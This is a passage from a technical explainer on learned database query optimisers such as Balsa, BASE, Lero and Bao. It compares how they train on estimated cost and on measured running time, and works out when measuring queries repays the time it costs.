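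In the cost stage, Balsa, like DQ, takes its training examples from dynamic programming. It uses queries with fewer than 12 tables and records every plan the search considers, including those it rejects. JOB yields about 516,000 examples in seven minutes. A value network then trains for about 24 minutes to predict the total cost of a query from a partial plan.

The running-time stage continues training the same network without freezing or resetting any layers or rescaling the running times. The network's predictions move from costs to seconds as it learns. In each round, Balsa plans all the training queries, the database runs the plans, and the network learns from the results. As in Neo, the target for a partial plan is the shortest recorded running time of any plan for that query that contains it. Neo retrains from scratch on its whole history in each round, but Balsa trains only on plans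 from the latest round, which let it match PostgreSQL's performance about twice as fast.

Balsa plans each query with beam search, which keeps a short list of promising candidates at each step. It repeatedly takes the set of partial plans with the lowest predicted running time, tries every possible next join, and keeps the 20 best sets. It stops when it has ten complete plans. Planning takes less than a quarter of a second per query on average. Keeping only one candidate (greedy search) led to slightly slower plans, but the other list sizes tested gave similar results.

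Balsa also limits the time it spends on bad plans. In the first round, every plan runs to the end, on the assumption that the cost stage has already ruled out extremely slow ones. After that, the limit for every query is twice the running time of the slowest query in the first round, and it drops if the slowest query in a later round is faster. For example, if the slowest query takes 30 seconds in the first round and 20 in a later one, the limit drops from 60 seconds to 40. The factor of two allows for random variation in running times.

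A plan that exceeds the limit is recorded as taking 4,096 seconds. This figure is a penalty meant to steer the agent away from similar plans, not a measurement or a lower bound. The penalty does little harm to a partial plan that also appears in a faster plan for the same query, because the target is the best time on record. But if the only plan tried with a certain first join times out, the network learns to expect a very long running time after that join, even if a different second join would have made the plan fast.

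Finally, Balsa has to try new plans, and choosing them at random often leads to timeouts. Instead, from its ten best complete plans, Balsa runs the one with the lowest predicted time that it has not run before. If the predictions are 5, 9.5 and 10 seconds and the database has already run the five-second plan, Balsa tries the plan predicted to take 9.5 seconds. If it has already tried all ten, it runs the one with the lowest predicted time. On the training queries, this method led to plans about 8% faster than those from an agent that did no exploring, and 14% faster than those from an agent that made occasional random joins. It also helped on unseen queries.

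### Results with and without the cost stage

Balsa's developers first measured how badly untrained agents perform by giving six agents random weights and having each plan 94 JOB queries. The median agent's plans took 45 times as long to run as PostgreSQL's, and the worst agent's took 79 times as long, or two and a half hours instead of two minutes. After training on estimated cost, but before running any queries, the agents produced plans that were at most 5.8 times slower than PostgreSQL's.

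The developers then compared three groups of agents. The first started by learning from PostgreSQL's full cost model, the second started with the sum of row counts, and the third skipped the cost stage. All three groups then learned from running times, and the developers recorded how long each took to match PostgreSQL on the training queries.

| Cost model in the cost stage | Time to match PostgreSQL |
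|---|---|
| PostgreSQL's | 0.3 hours |
| Sum of row counts | 1.4 hours |
| None | 3.8 hours |

These times leave out the cost stage, which takes about half an hour for the sum of row counts. Including it brings the total to about 1.9 hours, half the time needed without that stage. On a larger database the saving would probably be greater, because running plans would take longer but estimating their costs would not.

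The agents without a cost stage did eventually learn to plan the training queries well. By contrast, DQ did not converge when trained on running times alone, and Neo was still doing badly after three weeks when it started without PostgreSQL's plans. Balsa's developers credit its timeouts and careful exploration. However, on 19 queries held back for testing, the agents that had skipped the cost stage were unstable, and some failed badly.

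The next table shows how much faster Balsa's plans ran than those of each database's own optimiser, measured by total running time. CommDB is a commercial database that the developers do not name. In the slow-query test, the 19 unseen queries are those that take longest with the database's own plans.

| | PostgreSQL: training queries | Unseen queries | CommDB: training queries | Unseen queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
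| JOB, random test queries | 2.1 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| JOB, slowest queries as the test | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |
| TPC-H | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 1.0 times |

Balsa reached its best results after four to five hours. The gains on CommDB were larger partly because that database accepts instructions for fewer kinds of plan, which left Balsa fewer to search. TPC-H has fewer joins and evenly spread data, so Balsa had less to gain there.

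As with Neo, later tests were less favourable to Balsa. PostgreSQL generally did best in Lehmann and colleagues' comparison, which included Balsa. Lee and colleagues report that optimisers trained by reinforcement learning are often unstable on individual queries and can make some much slower. This partly fits the developers' own tests, where most of the queries that Balsa slowed down were short and so hardly affected the total running time.

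### What the cost stage contributes

The cost stage could help by keeping the agent away from disastrous plans, by giving the network useful features, or by training the network on far more plans than the database could run. Skipping the stage removes all three possible benefits at once, so the comparison above does not separate their effects.

Avoiding disastrously slow plans saves training time. PostgreSQL's plans for the 94 training queries take 115 seconds in total. Running the median untrained agent's plans once would therefore take about 86 minutes on one machine, compared with at most 11 minutes after the cost stage. The developers used two or three machines at a time, so the first round probably accounts for about half an hour of the 2.4-hour difference in training time. Some of the rest may come from the timeouts, because an agent that starts with a very slow plan also starts with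 a very long time limit and wastes time on bad plans until the limit falls.

A test by Chen and colleagues suggests that the starting point is only part of the explanation. They also started agents from random weights, a minimal cost model and PostgreSQL's cost model, but used their own method for the later training. The agents' initial plans took on average 27.4, 14.3 and 1.27 times as long as PostgreSQL's, respectively. The random agent needed about ten hours to overtake PostgreSQL, while the agent that had learned from PostgreSQL's cost model needed less than two. The minimal cost model only halved the initial slowdown, but the agent that started from it also overtook PostgreSQL much sooner than the random agent, probably because it had learned something that made later measurements more useful.

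The agents that skipped the cost stage did poorly on unseen queries, even though by the end of training they had good plans for the training queries and no longer chose disastrous ones there. Avoiding disasters therefore does not explain this result either. *Balsa* attributes it to coverage. A network that has seen few plans can fit them closely and still make very inaccurate predictions for others. Each round of measurements yields only about 700 examples, so matching the 516,000 from the cost stage would take more than 700 rounds.

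Two other results support this explanation. Balsa's developers built their own version of Neo, which starts from PostgreSQL's plan for each query and therefore avoids disasters at first without seeing many plans. It learned to plan the training queries fairly well, but its median total time on unseen queries varied between one and five times PostgreSQL's. (This version also had no timeouts and did no deliberate exploring, so the comparison is not a clean one.)

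The developers also combined the records of eight separately trained agents, which held 197,000 different plans compared with 27,000 for a single agent, and trained a new network on them without running any more queries. On PostgreSQL, the speed-up rose from 1.7 to 2.2 times on unseen JOB queries, and from 1.3 to 2.1 times when the test set consisted of the slowest queries. On 24 queries with join structures absent from JOB, an ordinary Balsa agent did not match PostgreSQL, but an agent trained on the combined records and then given 50 more rounds on JOB was 20% faster than PostgreSQL. This gain came from measured running times, so it does not depend on anything special about estimated cost, but it required eight times as many measurements, whereas the cost stage produces its examples with very little computation.

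The role of useful features is harder to judge because the network learns them from the same half a million examples. Resetting Balsa's output layer after the cost stage, as DQ does, would remove the agent's preferences but keep its features. Running the cost stage on a hundredth of the plans would show how much the number of plans matters. If the agent still did well on unseen queries after either change, whatever that change took away would not be the important factor.

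### Whether the cost model's errors survive the switch

The agent also learns the cost model's mistakes in the cost stage, and Balsa unlearns many of them in the running-time stage. Its plans became 4 to 40 times faster during that second stage across the JOB and TPC-H tests on both databases, so most of what it had learned by the end came from measurements. Its initial model did not distinguish between join operators, but after 25 rounds fewer than 10% of its joins were merge joins, which were slow on that system. It chose nested loops more often, and 85% of those used an index.

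Agents that started from the sum of row counts also ended up almost as good as those that started from PostgreSQL's cost model. If errors in the cost formula had persisted, two such different formulas should have led to a larger gap. But both formulas used PostgreSQL's row estimates, so this comparison could not show whether errors in those estimates had lasting effects.

Balsa's developers separately tested the effect of errors in the row counts by dividing the estimates by random numbers, typically about 5. This had little effect on the final plans, even though PostgreSQL's estimates for JOB were already off by a median factor of about 100. The result is encouraging, but a network can average out random errors, so the test does not show whether the agent can unlearn systematic errors, such as those caused by treating make and model as independent.

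The agent will probably unlearn systematic underestimates more readily than overestimates. As with LEO and Neo, it runs plans that look fast and so corrects estimates that were too low, but it may never run a fast plan that the cost model made look slow. Balsa's exploration helps when the fast plan is among its ten best candidates, but a query with nine tables has half a billion possible join trees. Balsa will run a fast plan that starts in five-hundredth place only if measurements of other plans happen to lower its predicted time enough.

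Separately trained agents seem to get stuck with different biases. One may rely on hash joins and another on nested loops, and the plans tried by eight agents overlapped very little. Combining their records corrects the biases that differ between agents. However, all eight started from the same cost model, so a fast plan that the model ranked far too low could be missing from every record.

A direct test would first train two groups of agents on cost models with opposite errors, for example one that overestimates the cost of index lookups tenfold and one that underestimates it tenfold. Both groups would then train on the measured running times of the same number of plans. If the group that started with the overestimate still used fewer indexes, and its queries ran more slowly as a result, the cost model's error would still be affecting the agents after they had trained on running time.

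## Correcting the estimated cost with measurements

Switching the reward from estimated cost to running time discards the whole cost model, even though it ranks many plans correctly. The alternative is to keep estimated cost as the reward and use measurements to correct it where it ranks plans wrongly. In the earlier example of four plans, cost model Z puts three of the six pairs in the wrong order. Plan D is in all three, so correcting D's estimated cost is enough to fix the ranking.

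| | Running time | Cost under model Z | Corrected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 s | 200 | 200 |
| Plan B | 3 s | 300 | 300 |
| Plan C | 60 s | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Plan D | 70 s | 190 | 190 × 40 = 7,600 |

### LEO: correcting the row counts

An early system of this kind was LEO, a prototype built into IBM's DB2 that Stillger, Lohman and colleagues described in *LEO* in 2001. DB2 saved the row estimates behind each plan, counted the rows that each operation actually processed, and compared the two after the query had finished. If an estimate was off by more than 5%, LEO stored a correction factor for use in later estimates:

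new factor = true fraction × old factor / estimated fraction

Suppose the statistics imply that 25% of products cost less than 100, but 50% actually do. The old correction factor is 1, so the new one is 0.5 × 1 / 0.25 = 2. If the true fraction later rises to 60%, the optimiser's estimate is 50% because it already includes the factor, and the next factor is 0.6 × 2 / 0.5 = 2.4. Every factor is therefore relative to the original statistics. LEO never overwrites those statistics, so an administrator can switch the corrections off.

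Counting the rows added less than 5% to running time. In tests on data that had changed since DB2 last collected statistics, the corrections led to plans up to 14 times as fast. For one join, the optimiser had estimated inputs of 1,149 and 290 rows and chosen a nested loop. Given the actual counts of 12,487 and 11,083 rows, it chose a hash join, and the new plan ran more than ten times as fast.

LEO helped only with queries similar to earlier ones. It could in principle detect correlations, by first correcting the estimate for each condition separately and then attributing any remaining error to the combination. But the prototype used this only for join columns, so it would still have underestimated the number of Honda Accords. LEO also left the cost formula alone. Stillger and colleagues believed that the formula was off by at most 10 to 15% when the row counts were right, which is well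 below the errors that Leis and colleagues later measured in PostgreSQL. (DB2 12.1 now combines its traditional optimiser with one based on neural networks, as Frendo describes in *Simplify Query Performance Tuning with the Db2 AI Query Optimizer*.)

Liu and colleagues tested their own version of LEO's method by using it to correct a learned model's estimates on a database whose contents kept changing. The table gives times for 3,000 queries of one type.

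| | Running the queries | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 1,088 s | 5 s |
| LEO's method | 1,015 s | 192 s |
| SWatcher+ | 986 s | 31 s |

LEO's method saved 73 seconds of running time but added 187 seconds of overhead. Most of the overhead came from updating the corrections whenever rows changed, whereas the original LEO updated them only after a later query revealed a new error.

SWatcher+, Liu and colleagues' own system, is more selective. It tracks a filter's true row count only if using that count would lead to a plan whose cost, calculated from observed row counts, is at least 1% lower. For these queries, it tracked about 1% of the filters and corrected 13% of the queries. It also corrects row counts for joins, because accurate counts for filters alone can make queries slower. On three other types of query, supplying the true counts for filters alone slowed between 16% and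 33% of the queries by at least 50 milliseconds each.

### BASE: correcting the order of plans

BASE, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, corrects the estimated cost itself, so it can make up for errors in both the row counts and the cost formula. It first trains an agent on estimated cost for about two hours. A second neural network, g, then gives each complete or partial plan s a factor, and multiplies the plan's estimated cost C(s) by it. The reward for each step is

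g(s_{t+1})C(s_{t+1}) − g(s_t)C(s_t)

These rewards add up to the corrected cost of the finished plan, which the agent tries to minimise. The factors all start at about 1, so the reward does not suddenly change scale, as it does when training switches to seconds.

BASE then repeats three steps: it runs some plans, adjusts the factors, and trains the agent on the corrected costs. It prefers to run plans that the agent is unsure about. It measures this by the entropy of the agent's choices, added up over the steps of the plan:

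−Σ π(a) log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of choosing action a. If two joins are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99%, it is only 0.06. For variety, BASE groups similar queries and takes one from each group. It also generates several plans per query while randomly switching off parts of the agent's network, because a trained agent would otherwise keep producing much the same plan.

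After the database has run a plan, BASE compares it with the plans it ran earlier. Two plans τ and τ′ form a discrepancy if their costs and running times put them in opposite orders, so that

(L(τ) − L(τ′)) × (C(τ) − C(τ′)) < 0

where L is the running time. For plans A and D under model Z, this is (2 − 70) × (200 − 190) = −680, so the pair is a discrepancy. A and B are already in the right order, which BASE tries to preserve.

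If τ is the faster plan in a pair, the loss for that pair is

max(0, g(τ)C(τ) − g(τ′)C(τ′) + δ)

The loss for a pair of plans is zero when the faster plan's corrected cost is lower than the slower plan's by at least the margin δ. With δ = 10, the losses under model Z are 20 for A and D, 120 for B and D, and 5,820 for C and D. Multiplying D's cost by 40 reduces all three to zero. Lowering C's cost to 170 would also put C and D in the right order, but it would wrongly move C ahead of A and B. BASE includes pairs that are already in the right order to discourage such corrections.

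Discrepancies become harder to find as the agent improves, so BASE adds a second term that uses all the recorded plans. The full loss is

λ × (sum of the pair losses) + |corr(gC, L) − 1|

where corr is the correlation between corrected cost and running time, and λ is a weight that increases during training. In the example, the correction reduces the second term from 0.53 to 0.002. If the correlation were perfect across all plans, the plan with the lowest corrected cost would also be the fastest. Neither term requires the corrected cost to equal a number of seconds.

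### How well BASE's corrections work

Chen and colleagues first compared how many training episodes an agent could complete with each reward in three hours on the Join Order Benchmark, with a 90-second timeout. The agent completed 226 episodes when trained on running time, because running plans took 92% of the time, and 88,524 when trained on estimated cost, about 390 times as many. Fewer than 5% of the plans from a fully trained cost-based agent were long-running, which suggests that only a small share of the estimated costs needs correcting.

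Some queries, though, need a large correction. The table covers four queries that Chen and colleagues picked as examples. It compares the plans chosen after BASE's corrections with those chosen by a network trained on uncorrected cost.

| Query | PostgreSQL's estimated cost for the new plan | Running time of the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| 8a | 2.3 times the old plan's | 70% of the old plan's |
| 12a | 1.1 times | 38% |
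| 19b | 55 times | 76% |
| 24a | 17 times | 27% |

Chen and colleagues also measured how often each cost model put two plans in the right order. Random costs did so for 51% of pairs, a minimal cost model for 61% and PostgreSQL's for 72%. Correcting PostgreSQL's costs with ordinary regression, which minimises the squared error of the predictions, raised this to 83%. BASE's pair loss raised it to 94% using the same recorded plans.

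The 94% accuracy probably overstates how well BASE would choose plans for a new query. Chen and colleagues do not report it separately for plans left out of the correction. BASE also compares plans for different queries, but the order of those plans does not affect any choice the optimiser makes.

A more direct test compared BASE with other ways of moving an agent from estimated cost to running time. Some agents used value networks, and others used policy networks, which, like ReJOIN's, only give each possible action a probability. The scores are geometric means of running time relative to PostgreSQL's, so a score below 1 is better than PostgreSQL's, and halving one query's time offsets doubling another's. Stack is a set of 500 queries over 100 GB of Stack Exchange data.

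| Network and method | JOB: at the start | JOB: after equal numbers of measurements | JOB: after long training | Stack: after equal numbers of measurements | Stack: after long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, direct switch | 1.20 | 1.87 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Value, DQ's method | 1.14 | 1.87 | 0.94 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| Value, RTOS's method | 1.15 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Policy, reward from a classifier | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
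| Policy, direct switch | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Policy, BASE | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Part of BASE's lead over DQ's method may come from the type of network, since the switch from costs to seconds can disrupt a value network's choices, as described earlier. The fairest comparison is with the policy network that switched directly to running time. BASE was well ahead of that network when both had used the same number of measurements. On JOB the two were almost level after long training, so the correction mainly saved measurements. On Stack it also led to better final plans.

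Chen and colleagues then compared BASE with complete learned optimisers, giving each ten hours of training. Balsa started from PostgreSQL's cost model in this test.

| | JOB: score after 10 hours | JOB: hours to match PostgreSQL | Stack: score after 10 hours | Stack: hours to match PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time only | 2.22 | more than 10 | 1.24 | more than 10 |
| Neo | 0.85 | 8.2 | 0.94 | 7.6 |
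| Balsa | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.75 | 5.2 |
| BASE | 0.64 | 4.7 | 0.61 | 4.3 |

The paper reports that BASE needs 30% less training time on average than earlier methods. BASE matched PostgreSQL over 40% sooner than Neo, but only 6% sooner than Balsa on JOB and 18% sooner on Stack. BASE's corrections also helped Bao, which reached its best performance on JOB after 2.9 hours instead of 3.8.

### Ranking plans instead of predicting their times

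An optimiser only needs to know which plan is fastest, so predicting every plan's running time is more work than the task requires. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Lero*, train a network to compare plans instead. It gives each plan a score, with lower scores for better plans, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(plan 2 is faster) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

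If plan 1 scores 1 and plan 2 scores 3, the predicted probability that plan 2 is faster is 12%. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the plan that was actually faster, which is 0.13 if that was plan 1 and 2.13 if it was plan 2. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so the network never has to learn how many seconds a plan takes.

Lero first learns from PostgreSQL's cost model, using random plans with made-up row counts, which takes about five minutes and requires no query execution. For each real query, Lero then gets several candidate plans from PostgreSQL by changing its row estimates. For example, it multiplies the estimates for all two-table joins by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, then does the same for all three-table joins. If PostgreSQL has underestimated the three-table joins by a factor of about 100, one candidate will be based on much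 better estimates.

Scaling the estimate for every set of tables separately would cover more errors but produce far too many combinations. Three tables form seven sets, so trying five factors for each would give 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations. Lero's method needs at most 15, and on three of the benchmarks it found an average of five to nine different plans per query. The database runs the plan with the best score, while idle machines run the others to provide more training pairs.

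The next table gives the total running time for test queries on four databases. One version of Bao also learned from running all of its candidate plans.

| | Film database | Statistics forum | TPC-H | TPC-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 1.15 h | 20.19 h | 0.94 h | 1.68 h |
| Bao, running all its candidates | 0.41 h | 13.85 h | 0.89 h | 1.57 h |
| Lero | 0.35 h | 11.32 h | 0.74 h | 1.47 h |
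| Fastest plans found | 0.19 h | 10.73 h | 0.72 h | 1.39 h |

These totals leave out the work done on idle machines. Lero and Bao also choose from different candidate plans, so the table does not show how much of Lero's lead comes from ranking. On the statistics forum, Lero slowed 9 of the 146 queries by more than a second, while this version of Bao slowed 29.

Zhu and colleagues also compared Lero with Balsa on the original JOB queries. On randomly chosen test queries, Lero's plans were 1.59 times as fast as PostgreSQL's and Balsa's were 1.55 times as fast. When the test set consisted of the slowest queries, Balsa's plans were 2.31 times as fast as PostgreSQL's and Lero's were 1.34 times as fast.

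This kind of training ignores how much slower the worse plan is. Confusing plans A and B adds one second to the running time and confusing A and D adds 68, but both pairs are labelled the same way. As with cost models Y and Z, two rankings can therefore order the same number of pairs correctly but have very different regrets.

*LEON* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines ranking with dynamic programming. Like BASE, LEON multiplies estimated cost by a learned factor. Dynamic programming only compares subplans that join the same tables and deliver their rows in the same order, so LEON trains the factor only on pairs of such subplans. In the salary query, LEON might learn whether a hash join or a nested loop joins Emp to Pos faster, but it does not need to learn whether either is faster than joining Sal to Pos.

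LEON mostly measures subplans that it ranks near the top with high uncertainty. It also penalises large changes to its previous ranking, so that a few measurements cannot erase all the information from the cost model. Chen and colleagues report that LEON consistently beat a conventional optimiser after three hours of training. However, planning with LEON can be very slow, as it was in Lehmann and colleagues' test.

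### Tuning the cost model's own parameters

The cost formula can also be adjusted without a neural network, by changing its weights. The 2013 calibration method set the weights once for each machine. Wu, Wang and colleagues instead look for the best weights for each query.

Their search works because a plan's estimated cost is a straight-line function of each weight. Suppose a query has three plans, and c is the weight for a random read.

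| c | Index plan: 100 + 100c | Mixed plan: 300 + 50c | Scan plan: 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **200** | 350 | 600 |
| 5 | 600 | **550** | 600 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 750 | **600** |

Different plans have the lowest cost at c = 1 and c = 9, so the search tries the midpoint and finds the mixed plan. It then splits each half the same way. If one plan has the lowest cost at both ends of a range, it has the lowest cost everywhere in between, because two straight lines cannot cross twice. The search can therefore skip the rest of that range. PostgreSQL has four weights to vary once the weight for a sequential page read is fixed at 1, so the search checks the 16 corners of a four-dimensional box instead of two ends.

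The database then runs the plans found, stopping any that takes longer than the best so far. It can also skip plans that share the slowest operations of a plan it has already timed. Most JOB queries had about a dozen different plans, but a few had hundreds. With time limits but without this skipping, tuning the whole benchmark took 34.5 hours. Tuning nearly halved the benchmark's total running time, though trying 100 random settings per query did almost as well. The systematic search helped more on some TPC-H queries. One took about 19 seconds by default, about 14 with a plan found by random settings, and about 4 with a plan found by the systematic search.

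Changing four weights cannot correct every error, because no choice of weights can give different costs to two plans with the same estimated amounts of work. Three TPC-H queries still took more than 20 minutes after tuning. Unlike BASE and Lero, the method also learns nothing that can be applied to queries it has not seen.

### Plans that were never run and corrections that go out of date

Correcting the estimated cost of a plan that has never run involves some guesswork. Like LEO, Neo and Balsa, BASE corrects underestimates more readily than overestimates, because it may never run a fast plan whose estimated cost is far too high. BASE favours plans for which the agent's predictions are uncertain, but the agent may predict with high confidence that a plan with an overestimated cost is bad.

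Corrections can also become wrong when the database improves its own estimates. In the LEO example, the statistics gave 25% and the true fraction was 50%, so the factor was 2. If DB2 collects new statistics and finds the correct 50%, applying the old factor would give 100%. Stillger and colleagues therefore say that LEO should adjust its factors whenever the statistics change. Discarding them all instead would lose information that the statistics do not contain, such as how many rows a join really produces.

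LEO's corrections would still be valid after a move from hard disks to solid-state drives, because the queries would produce the same numbers of rows. BASE's factors might not be, because they depend on how long each plan took on the old machine. PostgreSQL's estimated costs would stay the same unless somebody changed its weights, so nobody could tell from those costs that the factors were out of date.

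Rankings of plans should stay accurate longer than predicted times. If a table doubles in size and two plans take twice as long, the old times are wrong but the faster plan is still faster. Zhu and colleagues give this as a reason to train on comparisons. The order can still change, as in the earlier example from PostgreSQL's manual, where the planner preferred a nested loop for 10 rows and a hash join for 100.

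Zhu and colleagues tested Lero on changing data by starting with half of the statistics forum's records and adding the rest in four stages. After 1,000 queries, the total running time was 50% lower than with PostgreSQL's own plans. Because Lero kept running new candidate plans throughout the test, the result shows how well it adapts with fresh measurements but leaves open how long the old comparisons would have remained useful without them.

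## When measuring running time repays its price

Measuring a plan's running time saves time only if it changes which plan the database uses later. Whether the measurement is worthwhile depends on how long it takes, how much faster the new plan is and how often the query will run again. A signal that is quicker to obtain may be enough if it leads to the same choice.

### What each signal costs and reveals

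| Signal | Price | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | Almost nothing | How the cost formula ranks the plans, given estimated row counts |
| Cost from true row counts | Counting every intermediate result once, then almost nothing | How the formula ranks the plans when the row counts are right |
| Execution with a timeout | At most the time limit | The running time if the plan finishes, otherwise a lower bound |
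| Full execution | The plan's whole running time | How long the plan takes on one machine in its current state |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *JoinGym*, a training environment based on true row counts. They counted the rows of every intermediate result for 3,300 queries over the film database, 100 for each of the 33 structures in the Join Order Benchmark (JOB). The agent's reward for a join depends on how many rows the join produces, which the environment looks up in a table. A laptop can simulate thousands of queries per second this way, whereas a single large query can take days on a commercial database if the agent chooses a bad join order.

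True row counts depend only on the data, so one research group can collect them and others can use them on any machine. A query over nine tables has half a billion possible join trees but at most 502 combinations of joined tables to count. Counting still means running the joins, though, and Tao and colleagues note that doing this exhaustively can take months even for a simple query. The counts also go out of date when the data changes. They are therefore more useful for research on a fixed database than for a database in daily use.

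JoinGym's reward also ignores operators, so a hash join and a nested loop that produce the same rows get the same reward. Wang and colleagues accept this because Lohman put the damage from a bad cost formula at no more than 30%. The measurements from 2015 suggest it can be larger.

Agents trained with four standard reinforcement learning algorithms did well on most unseen queries, up to about the 90th percentile of cost, but the cost of their plans rose sharply for the rest. The reward contained no wrong row counts, so such errors cannot explain these failures. A more likely cause is that the agent sees only a short summary of each query, which does not determine how many rows a join will produce.

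The earlier example of four plans, A to D, which take 2, 3, 60 and 70 seconds, shows how much time a timeout can save. Suppose the planner picks B, and an administrator wants to know whether another plan is faster. Running A, C and D in full takes 132 seconds. If the database runs A first and then stops C and D once each has run longer than A, the test takes six seconds. Both methods show that A is the fastest. Full execution also gives the running times of C and D, which could help a model predict the running times of other plans, but the administrator does not need them to choose a plan for this query.

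### The break-even rule

Let P be the total time spent on measurements, s the time saved each time the query runs, and N the number of times it will run before the result goes out of date. Measuring pays if

P < s × N

Switching from plan B to plan A saves one second per run. The test with timeouts therefore saves time overall if the query will run more than six times, and the test without them does so if it will run more than 132 times. If the planner had picked D, switching to A would save 68 seconds per run. Even running the other three plans in full, which takes 65 seconds, would then save time overall once the query ran again.

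The saving s has to be net of any extra planning time, which recurs on every run. Because s is unknown before the measurement, the calculation has to use its expected value. If one query in five has a plan that saves ten seconds and the others have nothing to gain, the expected saving is two seconds per run. If an hour of machine time at night matters less than an hour of users' waiting, P should count for less.

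*Balsa* reports enough figures to apply the rule to a learned agent. PostgreSQL's plans for the 94 training queries take 115 seconds. Balsa's plans were 2.1 times as fast, so they take about 55 seconds and save about 60 seconds on each pass through the queries. Balsa reached its best performance after four to five hours of training. Five hours is 18,000 seconds, so the time saved equals the training time after about 300 passes.

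Balsa used 2.5 machines on average, and counting the time on all of them raises the break-even point to about 750 passes. That is probably too high, because some machines sat idle while others finished a round. On a single machine, training took less than ten hours, so it would break even in fewer than 600 passes.

A company that runs these queries every hour would complete 300 passes, and so recover the training time, in under two weeks. If it runs them once a night, that would take ten months, by which time its data may have changed enough for Balsa to need retraining. The number of passes needed also depends on how much time training saves. When the developers held back the slowest queries for testing, the training queries took only 44 seconds before training and became 1.3 times as fast. At that rate, five hours of training would take almost 1,800 passes to recover.

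Stopping the training early does not necessarily help. Balsa needed 1.4 hours of measurements to match PostgreSQL, and its plans saved running time only after further training.

The number of passes needed to recover the training time does not depend strongly on the size of the database. If every plan took 100 times as long, the measurements would take 100 times as long, but each pass would also save 100 times as much time. Training would then take about three weeks, and it would still take roughly 300 passes to recover that time.

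A trained agent can also speed up queries nobody has measured, an advantage these figures leave out. The 19 test queries took 24 seconds with PostgreSQL's plans, and Balsa's plans saved about ten seconds.

### Learning from feedback or counting in advance

A database can also learn from the queries that users run anyway. *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) compares this with collecting the information beforehand. The experiment used SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside other programs. The paper is mainly about teams of AI agents, but a simple program made the choices in this experiment.

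Each query looks for links between two groups of objects. SQLite can start from either group, and starting from the one with fewer links is faster. Some groups have hundreds of links and others only a few, but the program uses the average, 401, as its estimate for every group it has no record of. If a query starts from a group and visits 800 links, the program records 800. The next time that group appears in a query, the program will probably start from the other group.

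The alternative is to count the links in advance with extra queries and store the results. Ilin and Richtárik compared the two methods on three streams of queries, including all the time spent on measurement. In the favourable streams, a few groups that are slow to query appear often, while in the balanced stream such groups are common but the same one seldom returns.

| | Favourable, 48 queries | Favourable, 192 queries | Balanced, 48 queries |
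|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | 4.92 ms | 15.74 ms | 17.13 ms |
| Counting in advance | 7.53 ms | 18.71 ms | 10.45 ms |
| Feedback relative to counting | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| SQLite's own choices | 6.64 ms | 23.44 ms | 13.27 ms |

On the short favourable stream, the program needed detailed feedback from only six of the 48 queries, whereas counting in advance took 96 extra statements. Over 192 queries, the program's lead grew only slightly, from 2.6 to 3.0 milliseconds. Once both methods knew the slow groups, they took about the same time per query, so the initial saving became a smaller share of the total time.

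On the balanced stream, new groups of slow queries kept appearing. The program could identify such a group only by running a slow query from it, and then rarely had a chance to use that information. It also collected detailed feedback on almost every query. It kept spending time on measurements for which N in the break-even rule was very small, and it ended up slower than SQLite's own choices.

Counting in advance also has a break-even point. On the favourable stream, it took longer than SQLite's own choices over 48 queries but less time over 192. A straight line between the two results puts the break-even point at about 70 queries.

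The totals are only a few milliseconds, and Ilin and Richtárik designed the data to make the trade-off visible. Another database could have very different ratios, but the reason for the reversal should apply more widely: feedback is most useful when a few facts that are slow to learn come up repeatedly.

### Bao: fewer choices and fewer measurements

One way to reduce the amount of training needed is to give the agent less to learn. Bao leaves the planning to PostgreSQL and chooses only a set of hints for each query, such as an instruction not to use nested loops. The choice has to depend on the query, because *Bao* reports that turning off nested loops makes JOB query 16b three times as fast but query 24b almost 50 times slower.

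For each new query, Bao has PostgreSQL generate one plan per set of hints. A neural network predicts how long each plan will take, the database runs one of them, and Bao records its running time. One of the sets can be empty, so PostgreSQL's usual plan remains available.

If Bao always ran the plan with the lowest predicted time, it could miss fast plans in the same way as Neo. It therefore uses Thompson sampling. Bao randomly draws network weights from those that are plausible given the results so far, then runs the plan that the resulting network predicts to be fastest. When Bao has little information about a plan, its predictions for that plan vary widely between draws, so sometimes the plan looks fastest and Bao runs it.

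Suppose the predicted running times of two plans follow normal distributions, with a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second for the first plan, and a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4 for the second. The second plan then looks faster in 31% of draws. If further measurements leave its mean at 12 seconds but reduce its standard deviation to half a second, that falls to 4%. Bao therefore mostly measures plans that could still turn out to be the fastest. Each new draw requires retraining the network, so Bao makes one only after a certain number of queries.

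Measuring plans on users' own queries adds less running time than measuring them separately, because the queries have to run anyway. Trying a 12-second plan instead of a 10-second one adds two seconds, whereas running it separately would add all 12. But if the plan turns out to take an hour, the user has to wait. Where this risk is unacceptable, Bao can try the plans offline instead.

Balsa's developers compared it with Bao on the same JOB queries. Bao's plans were 1.6 times as fast as PostgreSQL's on the training queries and 1.8 times as fast on unseen ones, while Balsa's were 2.1 and 1.7 times as fast. Bao's speed-up on the training queries saves 43 seconds per pass. If an hour of training is enough, as in Bao's own tests, the time saved matches the training time after about 84 passes, compared with 300 for Balsa. This comparison is rough because the hour comes from a different experiment.

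Bao has to call the ordinary planner several times for every query, which can cancel out the gain on queries that take only a fraction of a second. Its developers recommend it for workloads in which a few long queries take up most of the time. It can also choose only among plans that its sets of hints produce, so it can miss a faster one.

### Searching offline for repeated queries

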